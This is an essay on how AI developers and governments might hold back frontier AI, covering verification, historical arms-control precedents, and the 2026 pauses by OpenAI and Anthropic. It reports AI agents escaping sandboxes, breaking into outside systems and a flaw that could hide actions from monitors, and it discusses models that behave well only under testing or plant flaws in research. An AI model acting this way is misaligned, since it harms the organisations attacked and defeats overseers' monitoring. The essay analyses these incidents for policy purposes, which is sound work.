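The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. He considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible, joint testing of models before release harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. This is roughly the order you would expect if disclosure were the main obstacle. Countries don't have to describe their AI to promise not to build a weapon, but a speed limit would require each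 to know how fast the other's AI was improving.

Some safety knowledge is easier to share. Song and colleagues compare it to the aviation safety information and standards that Boeing and Airbus exchange, because an accident hurts everyone and the information gives neither company much advantage. They suggest that AI rivals could cooperate on risk thresholds, evaluations and some verification methods. They also call for secure facilities where outsiders could test a model thoroughly without being able to steal it.

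In such a facility, two countries might load a model and an agreed set of tests onto a sealed computer that revealed only whether the model had passed. Both would have to believe the tests were valid. If an AI did the evaluating, they would also have to trust it, so this way around the political obstacle would depend on alignment. A treaty would therefore benefit most from safety methods that an outsider can check without seeing the rest of the design.

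### Research during the wait

Restraint creates time for safety research, but the rules also have to permit that research. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow to solve a hard version of the alignment problem quickly, so he wants AI to do much of the work. The agreement would have to give researchers capable models and enough computing to run them. Inspectors would need to distinguish alignment research from work on making AI more powerful, even though the two can use the same models and sometimes produce the same discoveries.

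Using AI in this way may save less time than it seems to, because people still have to check the results. Suppose alignment needs 10,000 researcher-years of work and 500 people can do it. Without AI, they would take 20 years. If AI did all the research and people could check it in a tenth of the time they would need to do it themselves, they would finish in two years, and governments could probably verify a halt for that long. If checking took half as long as doing the research themselves, they would need ten years, and the halt might not last. Adding more AI researchers would not shorten either period.

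Barrett and colleagues doubt the plan to rely on AI to solve AI safety unless it also gives human decision-makers the understanding they need. A misaligned AI might even produce persuasive research with a deliberate flaw. Researchers would then need methods for judging whether the AI is trustworthy before they could use its work without checking it. They could start with weaker models whose work they can still check, which is one reason to develop these methods before a halt begins.

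### How safety research affects the will to hold back

Better safety methods can reduce the computing and delay that restraint requires. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of AI models after the Hugging Face break-in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that this added 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, that means about 17 per cent less work from those models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered what its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* calls "more evidence of alignment". Faster and more reliable tests could shorten a delay like this.

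The earlier example of two rival countries shows how the burden of safety work and delay affects the incentives. With *v* at 0.5, holding back alongside the rival was worth 0.675 and rushing alone was worth 0.5. Suppose safety work and delay lower the value of holding back by 0.2. Holding back is then worth 0.475, so the country would cheat. If less burdensome methods reduce that loss to 0.1, holding back is worth 0.575, and the country has no reason to cheat on a rival it trusts.

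But safety research can also make it more tempting to rush. If we ignore costs and a new method cuts the risk posed by a country's own rushed system from 50 to 30 per cent, rushing alone becomes worth 0.7. That is better than holding back, although a 30 per cent chance of extinction is still terrible. If the method also cut the risk under mutual restraint from 10 to 6 per cent, holding back would be worth 0.705, and the two choices would be almost equal. Research therefore helps restraint most when it makes careful development cheaper or safer without doing as much for those who rush.

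Evidence of danger can make people more willing to hold back, as it seems to have done in September 2026, when the heads of several rival companies called for a slowdown after a series of AI-run cyberattacks and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* distinguishes an Anthropic model that wrongly thought its attack was part of a simulation from the more alarming case of an OpenAI model that knew what it was doing. Investigators can make this distinction much more easily when models write down their reasoning. If models write down less, the next incident may be harder to interpret, and people who want to carry on will find it easier to call it an accident.

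False reassurance has the opposite effect. In the two-country example, a country rushes if it puts the risk from its own system below about 33 per cent. If the true risk is 50 per cent but its tests suggest 25, it will rush, and it may sincerely believe it is being careful. An AI that recognises tests and behaves well in them could cause this kind of mistake.

A clearly defined technical problem can also make waiting easier to accept. A developer may refuse to wait until AI is "safe" but agree to wait until monitors can catch a particular kind of deception, because it knows what would end the delay. Pachocki has asked developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they need before they cross each threshold, according to Anews. This only works if researchers know which improvements would be enough.

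### Whether a permanent halt needs less

Much of this knowledge would be unnecessary if nobody intended to resume. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should step back from building AGI, at least for now, and wait for a consensus on a better path. A government that never meant to approve a superhuman agent wouldn't have to judge safety cases or show its secrets to a rival's inspectors. It would need enough evidence of danger to justify the ban, and a limit low enough to leave a wide margin for error. Someone who thinks alignment is hopeless with present methods could reasonably prefer such a ban to an approval system that may approve the wrong thing.

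Even so, somebody would have to keep working out which smaller systems had become dangerous as training methods improved. The view also depends on a halt lasting far longer than the evidence on verification supports, even though the chips and factories would still exist.

A very long halt could end through something other than AI alignment research, for example if humans with enhanced intelligence took over the problem. But Carlsmith points out that enhanced humans might seek power for some of the same reasons as AI. Another possibility is to copy human brains in software. The copies could work faster than people and in large numbers. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on copying brains this way, and he expects capable automated alignment researchers to arrive sooner. Either plan would still require people to judge whether they could trust a new and more powerful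 kind of mind.

Alignment research is also insurance in case the halt fails. Suppose a halt has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and that somebody builds a superhuman agent if it does. The chance of collapse within 30 years is about 79 per cent. If the agent would carry a 50 per cent risk of extinction without further research and a 20 per cent risk with it, the total risk over that period is about 39 per cent without research and 16 per cent with it. Research might make the halt more likely to collapse, for instance by helping secret projects. On these figures it would be worth doing even if it made collapse certain, because the total risk would then be 20 per cent. Without research, the halt would need a yearly chance of collapse below about 1.7 per cent to keep the total risk under 20 per cent.

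## How restraint has fared so far

The yearly chances of collapse in these calculations are guesses, because nobody has tried to halt advanced AI. The closest evidence comes from other technologies that countries or scientists agreed not to develop, and from the smaller steps AI companies and governments have taken since 2023.

### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. It forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the five countries that had tested one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. In return, the five promised to work towards disarmament and to share civilian nuclear technology.

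Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors measure the material, seal it, film it and check that none has gone missing. At first they concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq worked on a bomb for years without their noticing. They learned how far the program had got only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, though signing it is voluntary.

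In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, cheated, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has also found Iraq, Iran, Libya, Romania and Syria in breach of their inspection agreements, but none is known to have built a bomb. Several of these countries faced sanctions or air strikes for cheating. North Korea's success has left its neighbours in lasting danger, but they and their allies have so far deterred it from using its weapons.

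MIRI calls nuclear non-proliferation mostly successful and would borrow its export controls, monitoring, and mix of rewards and threats. But it points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty only limits who has a dangerous technology, while an AI halt would stop everyone, including superpowers, from developing one. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that leading powers will restrain themselves, because it let the five that already had nuclear weapons keep them.

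MIRI also sees an advantage in this difference. If frontier research continues, a cheater can wait for others to work out the method and then needs to hide only the final training run. If everyone has stopped, the cheater has to do the research in secret too. MIRI agrees with the policy researcher Helen Toner that keeping dangerous AI from spreading is very hard while frontier AI keeps advancing.

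### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is more like a halt because it bans all members, including the great powers, from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. President Nixon had given up the American programme in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

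The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then broke it on an enormous scale. Within about two years of signing, it set up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but didn't learn the size of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, who had helped run it, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. There were no inspections, so the Americans had no good way to show him that they had stopped.

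This weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project. Suppose the Soviet programme employed 20,000 people on average over the 15 years before Pasechnik left. If each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it each year, as in the earlier example, about 3,000 would have done so. Many of the staff didn't know what their work was for, and Soviet citizens couldn't easily leave or speak to a journalist, so the comparison understates how likely whistleblowing would be in an open society. But other countries would need whistleblowers most in closed societies.

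South Africa's apartheid government also broke the convention, and Iraq had a weapons programme between signing it and ratifying it. As far as anyone knows, none of these weapons caused a pandemic, partly because the governments that made them mostly kept them in storage. The low number of deaths is therefore evidence of how those governments behaved, and only weak evidence of how well the ban worked.

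### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that form it, so that the child can pass the change on. No worldwide treaty bans using it to create a baby, but more than 70 countries had prohibited it by 2020. They rely on national law, medical licensing, ethics committees and the disapproval of other scientists.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from the experiment was born later. He had used a forged ethics approval, and several foreign scientists who knew something of his plans hadn't stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China tightened its laws. As of 2025, no other scientist was known to have repeated the experiment.

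Grace used human genetic modification as an example of restraint without an explicit agreement, and the case mostly supports her. But restraint was unusually easy here, because most parents who might pass on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead, and a country that wanted smarter citizens would have to wait decades for them to grow up. The restraint may not last if editing embryos becomes more profitable, since a few American start-ups were already raising money for research on it by 2025.

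### Where AI differs

Superhuman agents would be a harder case than any of the three in most respects:

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Heritable gene editing | Superhuman agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value of what is forbidden | Almost none | Almost none | Small so far | Potentially enormous |
| Time a capable cheat needs | Usually years | Months to years | About a year until a birth | Perhaps months, given enough chips and the right methods |
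| Harm from one breach | A new threat that others can usually deter | Anything from no harm to a pandemic | Mostly harm to one family | Possibly everyone's death |

A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power, and one that gives up biological weapons can still make vaccines. With AI, the forbidden product may be a more capable version of the permitted one, and investors are already paying for it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest sale of shares to the public in history.

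The speed of algorithmic progress matters because inspection systems improve slowly. After the Gulf War, the nuclear agency took six years to adopt its stronger agreement. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, a hidden project with 1 per cent of the frontier's computing would catch up in less than four and a half years. Inspectors who took six years to close a loophole could therefore be too late, even if they closed it properly.

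Whether an agreement counts as a success depends partly on how much harm one breach can do. People reasonably call the nuclear treaty a success even though one of its nearly 200 members cheated and built a bomb. An AI halt with the same record would have failed if the member that cheated had built a superhuman agent that nobody could control.

The three cases show that governments can hold back for decades and that rivals can agree on rules. They also suggest that inspections matter. Nuclear inspectors missed things, but they had uranium and plutonium to count, and AI inspectors would similarly be able to count chips. The biological weapons ban relied on trust, and one of the two superpowers ignored it for most of its first two decades.

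### Promises before the pauses

In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading developer joined the pause, and none had promised to. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop quickly, but none did.

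At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. The promise was voluntary, but it covered build decisions and included both American and Chinese companies. However, each company would choose its own thresholds and judge whether it had met them, so rivals could learn very little from a company's claim to be keeping the promise.

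Anthropic made a similar pledge in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, saying it would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new version, it would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

You would expect this change in a stag hunt between developers who don't trust one another. A careful company can wait at little risk when its rivals are far behind, but when they are close, waiting may only mean that someone else builds first. Anthropic gives this reasoning explicitly in its new policy and leaves open the possibility that it would pause if its rivals did. But a promise that lapses when the race is close gives little protection, because that is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

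In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees can't commit their companies to anything, so the letter, too, was a request. But they have some influence, because developers depend on a small number of skilled people. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive gave an essay almost the same title.

### The pauses

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed some of their own work several times, mostly after their agents had got into systems they weren't supposed to reach:

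| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Running its frontier models in research with code or internet tools | From July, restored in stages |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
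| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days from 20 September |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

All of these were decisions by one company about its own systems, but they are a real change from 2023, when no leading developer would pause at all. They also count against the most pessimistic form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company never slows down while its rivals carry on. OpenAI said in August that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

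But a company can have selfish reasons for a pause like this. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Carrying on as before would have risked lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers. OpenAI had these incidents as a warning, but a superhuman agent might give none.

#### The eleven days in September

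The September pause is the best-documented case of restraint. After a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, and used them to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially use without its monitors detecting them.

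This was conditional restraint on a small scale. OpenAI stopped, found the flaws, fixed them and carried on. If it had only waited eleven days, the flaws would still have been there. The pause also shows how much the conditions depend on who sets them, because OpenAI both chose the standard and decided that it had met it.

Outsiders did have some access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a trial review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

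Rivals would have found the pause hard to rely on, because OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. A company that had slowed down in response, relying on public statements, could have spent about three weeks slowing down alone without knowing it. OpenAI broke no promise, since it had not agreed to tell its competitors. A collective pause would need at least a rule that each party announce a restart beforehand.

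#### The model that stayed inside

Shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI more than the short pauses did, because the company gave up a planned product while its competitors kept selling theirs. In November OpenAI presented the decision as part of a wider policy of "pacing the development and release of our models" and said its new requirements were slowing releases.

But OpenAI had already trained the model and still had it, so this is better evidence of how a company treats its customers' safety than of whether it would refuse to build a model.

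Anthropic's delay in November was closer to a build decision, since it postponed pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted better safeguards and a better-aligned model before it began. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic was also training sensitive models on isolated clusters to make them harder to steal. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress was too slow.

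The delay was partial, because smaller experiments continued and would make up some of the lost time. At six weeks, it was also short compared with the lead it put at risk. Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and the delay was nearly a quarter of that. American rivals were probably much closer. Nobody has yet learned whether a company would keep waiting once another had passed it.

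### Rivals who ask for limits

On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between the companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period.

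These are the four leaders Grace named in April when she asked whether they really couldn't agree on a pause. They agreed in public quite easily, but they didn't set a date for all of them to stop or a limit that none of them would exceed. The nearest thing to a shared commitment was that Anthropic promised to admit evaluators and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These voluntary promises could make later restraint easier to check, but they didn't restrain anybody by themselves.

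The Associated Press' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists obstacles including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would wait beyond 2026 while it worked on safety. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested that people could judge AI companies the way they judge airlines, by whether flights arrive on time without crashing. Airlines can compete this way because a regulator grounds anyone who flies an unsafe aircraft, but AI companies had no such regulator.

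On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord was voluntary and had no legal force, but it could still be useful, because an auditor who already works inside a company might one day check whether it was obeying a limit. However, the accord concerned how companies supervise themselves, and it left them to decide what to build.

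#### November's proposals

By 30 November, the same people were asking for stronger measures. In the second part of his essay, Amodei wrote that the only way to make every company comply was to put the rules into law. He wanted risk assessments before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before release, so the rules would cover all three kinds of build decision. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) adds that he suggested letting the government block training or releases.

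He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. This is close to targeting the loop in which AI improves AI without people, as Narayanan had recommended. If a company released a new generation every six months and the whole wait were added to its normal schedule, development would take a third to a half longer. The actual delay would be smaller, since engineers could do other work in the meantime.

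Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence the same day, and Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was no way forward without regulation.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and assessments have fixed costs that the largest companies can absorb but start-ups can't. This is a reasonable worry about paperwork, but a weaker objection to a power to block the largest training runs, because only the largest companies can afford those runs.

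The leaders may be sincere and still benefit from the rules they propose. Their actions are better evidence of sincerity than their statements. Anthropic announced a six-week delay eleven days after its shares went on sale, which is some reason to take it seriously, though six weeks isn't much to ask of investors. The pressure for restraint was stronger inside the companies. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely.

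In the eleven weeks between the two parts of Amodei's essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. California and the European Union already required developers of the largest models to assess risks and document their safety plans, but neither set a level beyond which nobody could train. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who warned that people might lose control of a superintelligence.

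So the companies had said they were willing to accept limits that also bound their rivals, but the American government hadn't set such limits. This fits the argument that a law is easier for companies than a private pact. It also means the obstacle, at least in America, had partly shifted from the developers to the government.

### The United States and China

The United States and China had few earlier agreements on AI to build on. Their officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to set rules, while the United States rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies.

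In September 2026, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither promised to hold back from building anything. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each government would tell the other.

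A call over a channel like this might keep the United States and China from going to war over an accident, but it wouldn't stop either country from training its next model. Suppose American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, which is a realistic case after the summer's break-ins. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that this wasn't a deliberate attack.

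Trump rejected that kind of restraint. He said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead of China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He didn't want to share information, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

A lead can also be a reason to slow down. If the United States was a year ahead, a six-week delay by every American company would use up only about a ninth of its lead, and a longer delay might still leave it in front. This is Carlsmith's idea of burning a lead. Trump seems to have seen the lead as something to protect, and on that view no lead is large enough to justify a delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence also gave him more freedom to approve talks, but still considered an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

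#### From Washington to Shenzhen

Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that through the dialogue the US and China would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could be valuable later, because rivals have to agree on how to measure danger before they can set safety conditions.

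American and Chinese military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China suspended an earlier military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the countries agreed to restore it, but they then used it little. China had cut off a means of preventing accidents in order to protest about something else. An AI agreement would face the same danger whenever the two countries quarrelled over Taiwan or trade.

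Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The dialogue, which was due to meet that month, doesn't seem to have held a separate session.

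The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had decided which operations count as major or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

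It was therefore a voluntary, spoken promise, weaker in form than the biological weapons ban, which had a written text. It also restricts only what armies do with AI, not what laboratories build. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says the promise has nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy and that American laboratories need to keep their lead. This may be why the two sides agreed so quickly. Amodei had predicted that rivals would find it easiest to ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, and neither country gives up much by keeping human commanders in charge of a war.

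Trump's own position was unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both he and Xi wanted regulations. At the same summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle the technology. He may have meant he would accept national rules but not international ones. If so, each country could restrain its own companies, but neither would have a way to check the other.

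The United States imposed the only binding limit in these months, and it acted alone. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Officials can punish companies that break the rule, but it is meant to hold back a rival while American developers carry on. China threatened countermeasures.

Export controls of this kind are also among the tools MIRI would use to enforce a halt, so the rule gives officials practice with one a treaty might need. But China is responding by developing its own chips. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy legally, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If it catches up, American export controls will matter less, and a future treaty will depend more on inspectors getting into Chinese factories.
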